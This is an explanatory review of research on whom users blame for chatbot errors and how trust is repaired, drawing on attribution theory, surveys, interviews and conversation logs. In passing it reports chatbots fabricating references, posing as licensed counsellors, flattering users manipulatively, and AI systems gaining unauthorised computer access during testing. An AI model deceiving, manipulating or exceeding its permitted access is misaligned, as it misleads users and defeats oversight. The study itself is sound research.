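# Whom users blame for chatbot errors, and what follows for accountability and trust repair

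## Who can be blamed for a chatbot's error, and what trust means

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible new text, some of which is false. Researchers study whom people blame for these errors and whether they then keep relying on the chatbot, complain to a company, or expect compensation. Most of the concepts in this research come from older work on how people explain and judge one another's behavior.

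Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a source for a claim in an essay. The chatbot gives an author, a journal, a year and a title, all plausible, but the article does not exist. The student copies the reference into the essay and submits it. The lecturer looks for the article, cannot find it, and fails the essay.

The error could be blamed on the model, the persona, the developer, the deployer or the user. The model is the trained AI system that produced the text. The persona is the character the chatbot presents through its name, voice, manner and way of speaking about itself, and a company can change it without changing the model. The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to users, and it may also be the developer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Bing, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The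 user, in this case the student, could have looked the article up. It can be hard for the student to tell the first four apart.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

"Whose fault was it?" can be a question about cause, responsibility or blame. In the example, the model's output and the student's failure to check it both caused the outcome. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard psychological account, in which a party is responsible if it is accountable for the event, given its causal part, its control over what happened, and mitigating facts such as coercion or ignorance. Blame adds moral criticism, after any excuse or justification has been considered. Responsibility requires some causal involvement and blame requires responsibility, but a party can cause an event without being responsible for it, or be responsible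 without deserving blame.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and only a legal person can bear it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under current American tort law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, carry legally relevant fault or pay a victim. The student may sincerely blame the model, but a court would have to look for a person or company to hold liable. People's views about who should pay can also differ from their views about who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and co-authors in which respondents assigned responsibility for machine-caused harm to developers and users alike, but expected developers to pay more.

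"Responsibility" is the ambiguous word of the four. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) drops it as "hopelessly equivocal". The paper cites a study that found at least four meanings of the word (wrongfulness, causality, foreknowledge and intentionality), and experiments in which experimenters told participants that responsibility meant blame. Answers about responsibility also shift less than answers about blame when a story changes what the person intended or could foresee. So two chatbot surveys may disagree only because one asked who was responsible and the other asked who was to blame. A participant who assigns the model 40% of the "responsibility" for a false reference may mean only that the model produced it.

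### Weiner's three dimensions

An attribution is a person's explanation of what or who caused an outcome. Much of the research on trust repair rests on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's account of attribution. According to Weiner (2018), people look for causes mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected. For example, drivers wonder why a car failed to start but seldom why it started. A student who already considers chatbots unreliable therefore has less reason to look for the cause of a chatbot's error than one who trusted it as they would a library catalogue.

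Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, argued that people sort the many possible causes of a success or failure along three dimensions. These are locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who succeeded or failed), stability (whether it lasts), and controllability (whether someone could have changed it at will). Applying these dimensions to the failed essay, with the student as the person who failed, leads to quite different forecasts.

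| The student's explanation | Locus | Stability | Who could control it | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in a hurry and didn't check" | Internal | Unstable | The student | No repeat, given more time |
| "I'm hopeless with these tools" | Internal | Stable | Nobody, as the student sees it | More errors, whichever chatbot |
| "This model makes up references" | External | Stable | The developer, perhaps | More errors from this model |
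| "Its search function was down that night" | External | Unstable | The deployer, perhaps | Little change |

The last column depends mostly on stability, or whether the cause lasts. Earlier researchers had credited locus, because people change their expectations more after a game of skill, which is internal, than after a game of chance, which is external. Weiner objected that skill also lasts and luck does not, so the comparison mixed two dimensions. People expect a failure to recur when they attribute it to a lasting cause, but their expectations may not change when they attribute it to a passing one. Weiner lists a dozen experiments that fit this principle, nearly all on students explaining results at school or laboratory tasks, and concedes that none is definitive alone. A study of shoppers by Folkes is closer to the chatbot case. Buyers who attributed a faulty product to something lasting,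 such as a bad company, wanted their money back, while those who attributed it to a bad shipment preferred an exchange.

Locus mostly determines whose next performance is in doubt. A student who blames their own haste will be wary of hasty work with any tool, while one who blames the model will be wary of that model. Controllability affects feelings more than expectations, since a cause the developer could remove gives hope only to someone who thinks the developer will remove it. Onlookers tend to feel anger when someone fails from a controllable cause, such as not trying, and sympathy when the cause is uncontrollable, such as lack of aptitude. Weiner adds that a cause can be beyond one person's control but within another's, as when a student fails because of an unfair teacher. An invented reference is such a cause if the developer could have prevented it but the student could not.

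Locus, whether a cause is internal or external, depends on whose failure is being explained. A flaw in the model is external to the student who failed the essay but internal to the chatbot that gave the wrong answer. Studies of chatbot apologies define locus relative to the chatbot, so an "internal attribution" there means that the chatbot's message places the fault in the chatbot.

### The Path Model of Blame

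People can explain an error without blaming anyone for it. The most detailed account of how they move from explanation to blame is the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory that Malle and colleagues set out in 2014.

People first notice that something has violated a norm, for example that the essay cites an article that does not exist. They then ask whether an agent caused the violation. If not, they may be angry or upset, but there is nobody to blame. If an agent did cause it, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, such as a student planting a fake reference to deceive the lecturer, blame is heavy or light depending on whether the agent's reasons justify the act. For an unintentional act, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the outcome (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity means being able both to foresee the outcome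 and to stop it.

Most chatbot errors fall on the unintentional branch, where the candidates for blame differ in their capacity and obligation to prevent the harm. The student could clearly have prevented it, since looking up a title takes a minute, and most lecturers would say the student had an obligation to do so. A deployer that sold the chatbot as a research assistant took on an obligation that the seller of a general chat program might deny having. The developer could foresee that a language model would sometimes invent references, but it is much less clear whether the developer could have stopped every instance.

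Malle and colleagues hold that a target of blame must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all. If people apply the same test to a chatbot's model, they should treat it as a cause of the error but blame someone else. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes how they might do so. When a dog bites a child in a park, people blame the owner who let it loose, because they count a failure to act as a cause and because the owner had both the duty and the means to prevent the bite. They blame company managers for workplace accidents on the same grounds. Experiments can test whether users treat a chatbot like the dog or like a person.

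Malle and colleagues support the theory with experiments in which participants read about a bad event and could ask whatever they liked before judging it. Participants tended to ask first who caused the event, then whether it was deliberate, and, if it was, why the person did it. The order held in a variant that offered participants information and gave them two seconds to accept or refuse it. The results for unintentional events fit the theory somewhat less well. Participants did ask whether the event was preventable, but they also asked for background and about other people who might have been involved. There is also little direct evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories in which the duty is beyond dispute. This gap matters for chatbots because nobody has settled who has the duty to check their answers. Nguyen and colleagues have since tested the theory's factors on mock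 jurors in cases of harm involving AI.

Other psychologists doubt that people weigh the evidence before they blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people react to a harmful event at once and then review the facts in a way that favours blame. In one of Alicke's experiments, participants judged a speeding driver to be more the cause of a crash if the driver was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than a present. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may reasonably have inferred that the drug-hiding driver was more reckless, in which case the inference came before the blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, takes a middle position, that judgements of blame and of cause influence each other. If Alicke is right, participants in chatbot studies who dislike AI companies may rate the developer as able to prevent an error because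 of that dislike, and their ratings would then not explain why they blame the developer.

### Social rules for machines, and excuses for oneself

All of these theories are about people judging people. Researchers usually extend them to machines through a thesis called Computers Are Social Actors, which goes back to work by Nass and co-authors in 1994. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the claim that people subconsciously apply to technology the social scripts they use with one another. On this view, a user may scold a chatbot, or soften when it apologises, without having decided that it deserves such treatment. Harland and colleagues base their review on the thesis because it lets researchers start from what they know about human apologies and look for differences. However, following a social script with a machine does not commit anyone to believing that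 the machine is at fault, and a user who snaps at a chatbot may still, on reflection, blame the company.

A second habit is the self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame something else for failure. It would lead the student to credit hard work for a good essay and blame the chatbot for a failed one. Weiner reports a related pattern among prisoners, who judged the causes of their crimes to be less lasting than prison officials did. The chatbot is easy to blame because it took a visible part in the work and will not resent the accusation. But Malle and colleagues note that victims of severe accidents often blame themselves, because they believe they could have prevented what happened. A student who knows that one search would have exposed the false reference is in a similar position. Later experiments test the two tendencies against each other.

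### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The student who submitted the reference unchecked trusted the chatbot in this sense. A student who looks up every reference uses the chatbot but hardly trusts it, so how often people use chatbots is a poor measure of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring that manager bad news. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties that seem to act of their own will, and applying it to chatbots relies on the same assumption as Computers Are Social Actors.

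Trust depends in part on how trustworthy the other party seems, and Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three components. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts. Integrity is following principles that person finds acceptable. A false reference most obviously counts against the chatbot's ability. If the student learns that the deployer knew about the problem and still advertised reliable references, the error also counts against the deployer's integrity, and perhaps its benevolence.

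The distinction between ability and integrity matters because people draw different conclusions from a single lapse in each. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that people judge ability more by one excellent performance than by one poor one, because competent people sometimes perform badly but excellence is hard to fake. They judge integrity more by one dishonest act than by one honest one, because they assume that only dishonest people cheat, and even dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them. An apology admits guilt and promises improvement. After a lapse of ability, the admission does little harm and the promise is believable, but admitting a lapse of integrity severely damages trust.

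Kim and colleagues tested this on 200 business students, who watched a video of a job applicant accused of filing a false tax return in an earlier job. In one version the applicant had not known the tax rules (a lapse of competence), and in another the misfiling was deliberate (a lapse of integrity). The applicant either apologised or denied it. Apology generally worked better for the lapse of competence, and denial for the lapse of integrity. This pattern appeared in ratings of the applicant's integrity, willingness to hire and the duties participants would assign, but not in ratings of competence or general willingness to take a risk on the applicant.

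The applicant was a human stranger, so the result may not apply to chatbots. People forgive a lapse of ability because anyone can have a bad day, which in Weiner's terms is an unstable cause. A user who thinks software doesn't have bad days may see one invented reference as a lasting defect. The word "invented" also suggests deceit, and a user who suspects deceit may treat a failure of ability as a failure of integrity.

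### From attribution to trust, and to demands on companies

These theories suggest two links for the evidence to test, one of which runs from attribution to trust. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, connected Weiner's dimensions to the components of trustworthiness. In their model, the damage to trust and the chance of repairing it depend on what the injured person thinks caused the harm. Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021), in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, found support in two experiments for a sequence in which an extensive apology makes a repeat seem unlikely, the offender then seems fairer, and trust recovers. For a chatbot, this recovery is not always good. Harland and colleagues distinguish undertrust, which keeps people from using a system that would help them, from overtrust, which exposes them to its errors.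 If the model still invents references, an apology that restores the student's trust does harm. The aim should be calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is.

Whom people blame also affects what they demand of companies. A student who blames haste has no reason to complain to anyone, while one who blames the deployer may want a refund, a warning label or a change in the law. Even then, the demand may have no effect. Malle and colleagues think people blame organisations in much the same way as they blame individuals, but doubt that the blame often reaches the organisation. Customers rarely deal with a corporation face to face, a letter of complaint may go unread, and a customer who stops buying changes their own habits more than the company's. Blame begins to regulate a company only when many people join in or another organisation takes up their complaint.

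## Whom users name in surveys and interviews

In most surveys about chatbot errors, people blame the company or its designers more often than anyone else. How often they do so depends on which answers the researchers offered and what the chatbot had done. Interview studies include far fewer people, but they show how people decide whom to blame.

### Polls about companies' chatbots

The largest survey, by the polling company YouGov, asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's AI chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) named the company using the chatbot, and 26% named the chatbot's developer. Only 3% named the customer, and another 3% said nobody was to blame. The survey probably dates from 2024, because YouGov cites as a recent example an airline chatbot that promised a passenger an unavailable discount, and a Canadian tribunal decided that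 case in February 2024.

The four answers that YouGov reported do not include the chatbot itself. They add up to 86%, and YouGov does not explain the other 14%, who may have said they did not know. At most 14% blamed the chatbot if it was an option, and the survey cannot show how many would have blamed it if it was not. The question was also about a business that uses a chatbot to deal with its customers, where the deployer and the developer are easy to tell apart. The split between 54% and 26% does not apply to people who use ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI is both the deployer and the developer.

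Because each person could give only one answer, the survey also doesn't show how people divide blame. Suppose every respondent put half the blame on the company, 30% on the developer and 20% on the customer. YouGov would have reported that 100% blamed the company and nobody blamed the customer. Only 3% named the customer, but many more may think that a customer who acted on an unlikely answer was partly at fault. The survey also doesn't distinguish people who were furious with the company from people who only just picked it over the developer.

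It is also unclear what kind of judgement people were making. YouGov's report uses "blame", "responsibility" and "onus" for the same answers. *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests*, a trade report from Research Live, describes the answers as being about who should make sure that chatbots give accurate information. In the Path Model, such a duty to prevent errors is one of the grounds for blame, not blame itself.

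YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information that their chatbots give on their behalf, and 71% agreed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them held the company responsible without naming it as most to blame. The figures were similar for older channels, with 79% holding companies responsible for errors on their websites and 76% for errors by customer service staff. Agreement about chatbots was highest in Britain (81%), Australia (80%) and Hong Kong (78%), and lowest in France (57%), India (63%) and Germany (64%). These differences may have little to do with AI, since the British figure was 24 percentage points above the French one for chatbots and 21 points above it for websites.

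Some people also blame organisations that neither built nor deployed the AI. For *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, BBC and Ipsos (2025) asked British adults about errors in AI assistants' answers about the news. They found that 35% agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news. On a narrower wording, 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name even when the AI's summary introduced the mistake. Under the Path Model, people should rule out the news outlet early, because it did not cause the error. BBC and Ipsos suggest that people hold it responsible because its name appears beside the summary. The BBC has an interest in this finding because its own reputation is at risk, but the figures suggest that people may blame an organisation simply because they recognise it.

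A more recent British poll by YouGov covered a more serious problem than a wrong answer. It followed reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers while companies were testing them. Most people (56%) held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible. Another 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government or regulators, 7% chose the company whose computers the AI had entered, and 14% did not know. These answers add up to 99%, so respondents apparently could not choose the AI itself. The wording also treats the developer and the deployer as one company. Asked about prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and only 24% favoured industry self-regulation. At least 8% of respondents therefore supported company liability without holding the company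 most responsible in this case, a gap similar to the one Lima and co-authors found.

### Surveys that let people name the AI

A survey can show that people blame the AI only if the AI is one of the possible answers, as it was in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had received misleading answers from it. The paper calls these answers "deceptive", but its definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Participants most often reported oversimplified answers (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual inaccuracies (40%), so most of their complaints were about what other studies would call errors.

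Half of the participants held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible and 10% the users. The company seems to have been a separate option, which would account for at least some of the remaining 18%. The share for the AI is higher than in YouGov's survey, where it was at most 14%, and the share for users is higher than the 3% who named the customer there. But the two surveys differ in several ways. Zhan and colleagues asked people about a tool they used themselves, and their participants had all noticed it going wrong.

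The last difference matters because people who notice no errors have nobody to blame for them. According to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine people who look up facts with AI every day say they have never known it to make something up. These users may trust chatbots most, but Zhan and colleagues screened them out. Among the remaining participants, those who said ChatGPT misled them very frequently tended to hold the designers responsible, while those who said it rarely did leaned towards the company. The first group contained only 16 people, or 7% of participants. How often people felt misled was the only factor related to responsibility in the paper's table of results, although its abstract also mentions education.

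In *Exploring How Users Attribute Responsibilities Across Different Stakeholders in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen, Tsai and Yuan (2024) surveyed 1,173 people about normal and abnormal recommendations on YouTube Kids, a video app for children. In both cases, respondents assigned more ethical responsibility to the AI than to companies or developers.

People judging a normal recommendation have nothing to blame anyone for, so this result conflicts with the polls less than it first appears to. Their answers may partly reflect the AI's causal role in picking the video, and so may their answers about abnormal recommendations. Unlike a chatbot, a recommendation system may also show viewers a video when they have asked for nothing, so there is less reason to think of the user. The survey shows that people readily assign responsibility to an AI system when researchers invite them to, but it is weak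 evidence that they would blame a chatbot more than the company behind it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 815 people in the United States read short stories about harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrived to find the restaurant closed. A ranking gives more information than a single choice because it also shows whom people put second, so it can distinguish someone who thinks the customer was partly at fault from someone who puts the customer last. It does not show how much more responsible people consider one party than another, and the experiment did not allow ties. The experiment also combined the developer and the deployer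 into one answer, so the rankings cannot show how people would divide blame between the restaurant and the company that supplied its chatbot.

### The reasons people give

Zhan and colleagues also interviewed 12 of their survey participants in early 2024. Interviewees could name more than one party. Eight named the developers, five the "hosting platform" and four the users, while only one held ChatGPT solely responsible. Zhan and colleagues used "developers" for the engineers who built ChatGPT and "hosting platform" for OpenAI, the company that employed them. Both groups of interviewees were therefore blaming what is usually called the developer, but some had its staff in mind and others its management.

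Interviewees gave different reasons for naming the engineers or the company. Those who named the engineers thought that whoever designs the system should make it choose its sources well and check its data from the start. One who named the company thought the engineers had no control, because the company decides how ChatGPT operates and what it says. Another compared ChatGPT to eBay and Amazon, and expected those companies to take responsibility for what they publish. This comparison is about who had a duty to prevent the error, whereas the reason given for naming the engineers is about who could have prevented it.

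Nine of the 12 interviewees argued that ChatGPT should not be held responsible because it is not conscious and does not mislead anyone intentionally. Their reasoning is close to Malle and colleagues' condition that a target of blame must be able to understand norms and adjust to them. One of the nine said of a wrong answer, "I take it as incompetence." This treats the error as a lapse of ability rather than integrity, which should make trust easier to restore. The interviewee who did blame ChatGPT explained that they had dealt only with ChatGPT and had not considered that anyone else might be involved.

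The survey had suggested that about a fifth of users hold ChatGPT responsible. A fifth of the 12 interviewees would be only two or three people, so the difference between the survey and the interviews could easily be chance. It may also be that people drop this answer when they have to give reasons, as a theory based on automatic social habits would predict.

The four who named users mostly meant that they did not know enough about ChatGPT to use it well. One had seen friends use it for advanced tasks and concluded that there was "nothing wrong with the machine". None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences from a misleading answer, so they had little to be defensive about. People who have been harmed may judge themselves more harshly, or have more reason to blame something else. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues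 (2026) interviewed nine people who had developed false beliefs or suffered other psychological harm during long conversations with chatbots. Looking back, some used phrases such as "stupid" and "I was just wrong". The researchers did not measure blame, and a person can feel stupid and still think the company was at fault. Observations of deployed chatbots show that people also criticise themselves while working on a task with one.

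Some interviewees and users draw finer distinctions than most surveys allow. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, found that participants distinguished between "the code," "the programmer," and "the company stakeholder" when they explained who was responsible for an error. On Character.AI, a platform where users can create chatbots for other people to talk to, the character's creator could also be responsible. That person, rather than the deployer or the person talking to the chatbot, may have written the description that led to a harmful reply. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that the platform's users hold conflicting views about who is responsible for what its chatbots write.

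### How blame moves from case to case

The most detailed interviews on this question concern manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call dark patterns, replies that manipulate or deceive users into beliefs or actions they might not otherwise have chosen. The term originally described website design tricks, such as hiding the button for cancelling a subscription. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people over video about 11 short conversations they had based on real incidents. For each conversation, participants read a user's request and two replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in random order.

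The interviewers first asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying that one reply was manipulative. If a participant saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the kind of manipulation in question. They then discussed which reply the participant preferred, how it would feel to receive it and what a user could do about it. Finally, participants who saw manipulation said who was responsible, for example the model, the company or its developers, or the user.

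Their answers changed with the case. When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two said nobody was. When it listed academic references that did not exist, 13 named the model, 11 the company and two the user. In a third case, a user asked for an honest guess at their IQ "without flattery" and the chatbot put them in the top 1–2% of the population. Six participants held the user responsible, reasoning that users should know better than to trust such praise.

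The case of the false references is the closest to the student's failed essay. For the references, 13 participants blamed the model and 11 blamed the company, a difference too small to conclude that users generally blame the model more for such errors. The company's count fell by half from one case to the other, which is more striking. However, the three answers about references account for only 26 of the 34 participants. The others may have divided the responsibility, been unsure or seen no manipulation.

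Participants who named the company thought that someone must have built the chatbot to behave this way, or at least allowed it to, and that the company probably benefited. Those who named the model said the behaviour had developed in it without anyone planning it. One thought that "the model itself might have bias", and another attributed the behaviour to the nature of a language model. A chatbot that claims to be a counsellor looks like a designed product, while a false reference looks more like a malfunction.

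Shi and colleagues also connect blame to whether people noticed the manipulation. Participants who noticed it and considered it deceptive often blamed the company, because they saw it as a deliberate design choice. Those who missed it, or thought it was normal chatbot behaviour, more often named the model or the user. The Path Model offers an explanation. Someone who sees a reply as an attempt to manipulate has already judged it intentional, and then has to decide whose intention it was. Most people would find it easier to believe that a company wanted users to stay longer or buy something than that the model did. Someone who sees only a friendly or long-winded reply has no intention to explain, and on later learning that it was misleading, would most naturally blame the model for going wrong or the user for believing it.

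The number of people who noticed each case fits this account. Before any explanation, 29 of the 34 noticed the false counsellor but only 17 noticed the flattery. (A later passage in the paper implies 25 for the flattery, perhaps because it includes people who agreed after the interviewer explained it.) However, the false counsellor was also more dangerous and broke a clearer rule, and either difference could have increased the company's share of the blame even if noticing had no effect. Shi and colleagues did not report, for any one case, whether people who noticed the manipulation blamed different parties from those who didn't. They also used only one story for each kind of manipulation, so the link between noticing and blame is their reading of the interviews, not a measured effect.

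Manipulation probably also draws more blame to companies than factual error does, because merely asking whether a reply is manipulative suggests that somebody might have meant it to be. A chatbot can give the wrong opening hours without anyone intending it. Shi and colleagues point out that users overwhelmingly blame the company for dark patterns on ordinary websites, such as hidden buttons, which a designer usually chose deliberately. A language model's flattery can also be a side effect of training on people's ratings, which tend to favour agreeable replies. Participants were divided over chatbots partly because they could not tell whether manipulation was deliberate or a side effect.

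The sample also limits the results. All 34 participants were between 18 and 29, had used a language model at least five times in the previous month and came to the study through social media. Many were studying computing or a related subject. The participants were judging what happened to an imaginary user, so the six who held the user responsible for believing the flattery were not blaming themselves. Someone who had repeated the IQ score to friends might have answered differently.

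### What a disclaimer does to blame

Some participants could not decide whom to blame. One said something felt wrong but did not know who was responsible, and another suspected a "technical issue" that nobody had intended. A third held both the model and the company responsible, but thought the company's disclaimer put it "in a grey area". Chatbots often carry such disclaimers. ChatGPT's reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

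A disclaimer can make people unsure whom to blame because it bears on both conditions for blaming someone for an unintentional harm, which are an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Telling users to check the answer gives them more of the obligation. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticises the ChatGPT notice for this, arguing that it moves the burden of verification onto users while the chatbot goes on giving confident, persuasive answers. But the notice also shows that the company foresaw errors, and foresight is part of the capacity to prevent them. A disclaimer can therefore make a company seem honest about its product or careless in releasing it.

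Whether a warning to check important information moves blame onto users may depend on how easily they can check. One person whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed thought that anyone who accepts ChatGPT's terms of service should always check its answers. Another, a solicitor, checked nearly everything but admitted to feeling "incompetent" when an answer concerned an unfamiliar subject, and said they would then accept it as true. A warning is of little use to someone in that position. Most interviewees wanted better safeguards or third-party checks as well as care from users.

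Neither study compared people who had seen a disclaimer with people who had not. The interviews show that some users think disclaimers matter, but not how much a disclaimer would shift the blame. Courts decide a disclaimer's legal weight on other grounds.

### Folk theories of chatbot error

Whether people see an error as a design choice, a malfunction or their own mistake depends partly on how they think chatbots work. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal models that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. "Folk" refers to the kind of explanation, not the person who holds it, so a researcher who can describe precisely how a language model is trained may still call it "just autocomplete" in conversation. Such phrases usually contain some truth, but people go wrong when they treat one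 feature of a model as a full account of it.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how ordinary people form these theories. Participants had ideas about where chatbots get their knowledge and how they process it, what chatbots are like, and what users should expect from them. They formed these ideas by guessing at the meaning of terms such as "machine learning", by trying chatbots out and by comparing them to familiar objects. The theories influenced how they used chatbots. These comparisons could plausibly affect blame too, though the study did not examine it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may expect it to find real documents, and may judge a false reference more harshly than someone who thinks of it as a writer.

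The best evidence on how users explain errors comes from students. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students about hallucination, the usual term for false output that a language model presents as fact. The students described examples they had seen, how they recognised them and why they thought they happened. They most often mentioned false or incorrect references, but Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect this is because references are easy to check. Subtle reasoning mistakes may be just as common but go unnoticed.

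Fifty-two students tried to explain the cause, nine of them with some hesitation. Most pointed to how the model generates text, and over 40% of the comments on this theme mentioned that it predicts likely words from statistical patterns, which is broadly correct. Others thought that a model searches an internal database and makes something up if it finds no answer. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". In twenty comments, students blamed the training data, half the time for gaps and most of the rest for errors. A few students suspected a bug in the code, and some blamed unclear or incomplete prompts.

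Even among students about to graduate in computer engineering, some still held the database theory. It may be more common among the general public, but one class at one university is not enough evidence to infer that. The students also answered under their own names in an academic setting and could look things up first, and at least one mentioned having done some research. More of them may therefore have given the statistical explanation than would have thought of it when a chatbot actually made a mistake.

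Shoufan and Esmaeil did not ask who was responsible, but each theory suggests one or more targets of blame. In some cases, people interviewed by Zhan and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues made that connection.

| Theory of the error | Whom it makes responsible | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot searched a database that had a gap | The developer, for leaving the gap or for letting the chatbot fill it with an invention | Inferred |
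| The training data contained errors or bias | The developer who chose the data, or the model that now has the bias | Interviewees of Zhan and colleagues named developers; one of Shi and colleagues' named the model |
| The program has a bug | The developer, or nobody if it seems like an accident | One interviewee of Shi and colleagues suspected a technical issue and hesitated to blame anyone; the link to the developer is inferred |
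| The user wrote a poor prompt | The user | Some interviewees of Zhan and colleagues said so |
| The model predicts words without checking whether they are true | The model, or the company that released it knowing this | One interviewee of Shi and colleagues blamed the model's nature; the link to the company is inferred |

The interviews show that particular people reasoned in this way, but no study measured these links by asking a large group both why an error happened and who was to blame, then comparing the answers. Shi and colleagues argue that people's theories about a model, especially about whether it has intentions, shape their judgements of responsibility. Some of their participants thought that a flattering model was trying to persuade them, others thought that it was only predicting text, and a third group knew that it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed.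 It is reasonable to guess that the first group would blame the model more. Causation could also run the other way, with people who already dislike AI companies preferring a theory in which the company did something wrong, as Alicke's account of blame would predict.

The table also shows that people's explanation of an error does not determine whom they blame. Two people may agree that a model gave a biased answer because of its training data, yet one may blame the model, as the nearest cause, while the other asks who could have prevented the bias and blames the engineers who chose the data. Teaching people how language models work would correct some of their explanations, but it might not bring their views on blame closer together.

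Folk theories may have a clearer effect on what people expect next. In Weiner's terms, a gap in a database is a cause that someone can remove. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that students who blame hallucination on such gaps may assume that complete training data would end it. They cite work by Kalai and co-authors showing that models can make factual errors even about subjects their training data cover well. These students may therefore trust the next version of a chatbot too much. A student who blames a poor prompt may keep rewriting it when looking up the answer would be quicker.

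The students' theories also leave out the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot. The students attribute errors to the model, its data, its code or the prompt, but Lin stresses that a chatbot is a larger system built around a model. The deployer may decide what instructions the model receives, which documents it can search and what filters its answers pass through. If an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund policy, the airline may have failed to give it access to the current policy, a problem that better training data would not have fixed.

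Respondents to YouGov's survey of 17 markets most often blamed the company that deployed the chatbot. They held companies responsible for errors by chatbots, websites and human staff at similar rates, although these errors have different causes, so they probably did not base their answers on which part of the system had failed. They may simply expect a business to take responsibility for whatever it tells customers, regardless of what caused the mistake.

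## What users do when a deployed chatbot gets something wrong

Unlike surveys and interviews, which ask people whom they blame, records of real conversations show how users respond to errors unprompted. They correct the chatbot, test it, question it, scold it or leave. Unless they leave, they direct their response at the chatbot, but that may only be because nobody else is there to reply. A customer who shouts at a call-centre worker may still blame the company.

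### Four responses in ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed study of such conversations is a master's thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025). Erdal searched WildChat-1M, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, for users who kept returning to a chatbot's error. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, collected the conversations between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, to people who agreed to be recorded.

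Erdal kept English conversations of at least six turns and removed those that contained code or a lot of toxic language, which left 97,729. Erdal then searched for words such as "wrong" in users' messages and for conversations in which the chatbot apologised twice in a row. The matches, after reading, and one chance find provided 24 conversations, and the thesis analyses excerpts involving six users line by line. The 24 conversations cannot show how common each response is, because the method finds people who objected to an error at least twice and misses those who corrected it on the first try or gave up at once.

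The simplest response is to contradict the chatbot. One user asked about the asteroid Perdix, received the wrong catalogue number and replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" People often phrase a correction as a question to spare the other person embarrassment. Another user wanted a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. The chatbot wrongly said the case involved a woman sterilised without her consent and then, in a new conversation, a girl whose parents refused her a blood transfusion. After two short corrections failed, the user pasted in about 175 words of accurate information and later thanked the chatbot for the result. Erdal thinks this user was working around a faulty tool. The user never asked why the errors had happened and showed little sign of holding anyone to account.

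A third user quoted a hymn and, when the chatbot named the wrong one, said it was wrong but didn't give the correct title. Erdal interprets the omission as holding the chatbot responsible for not knowing better, though the user may have left out the title just because it was quicker.

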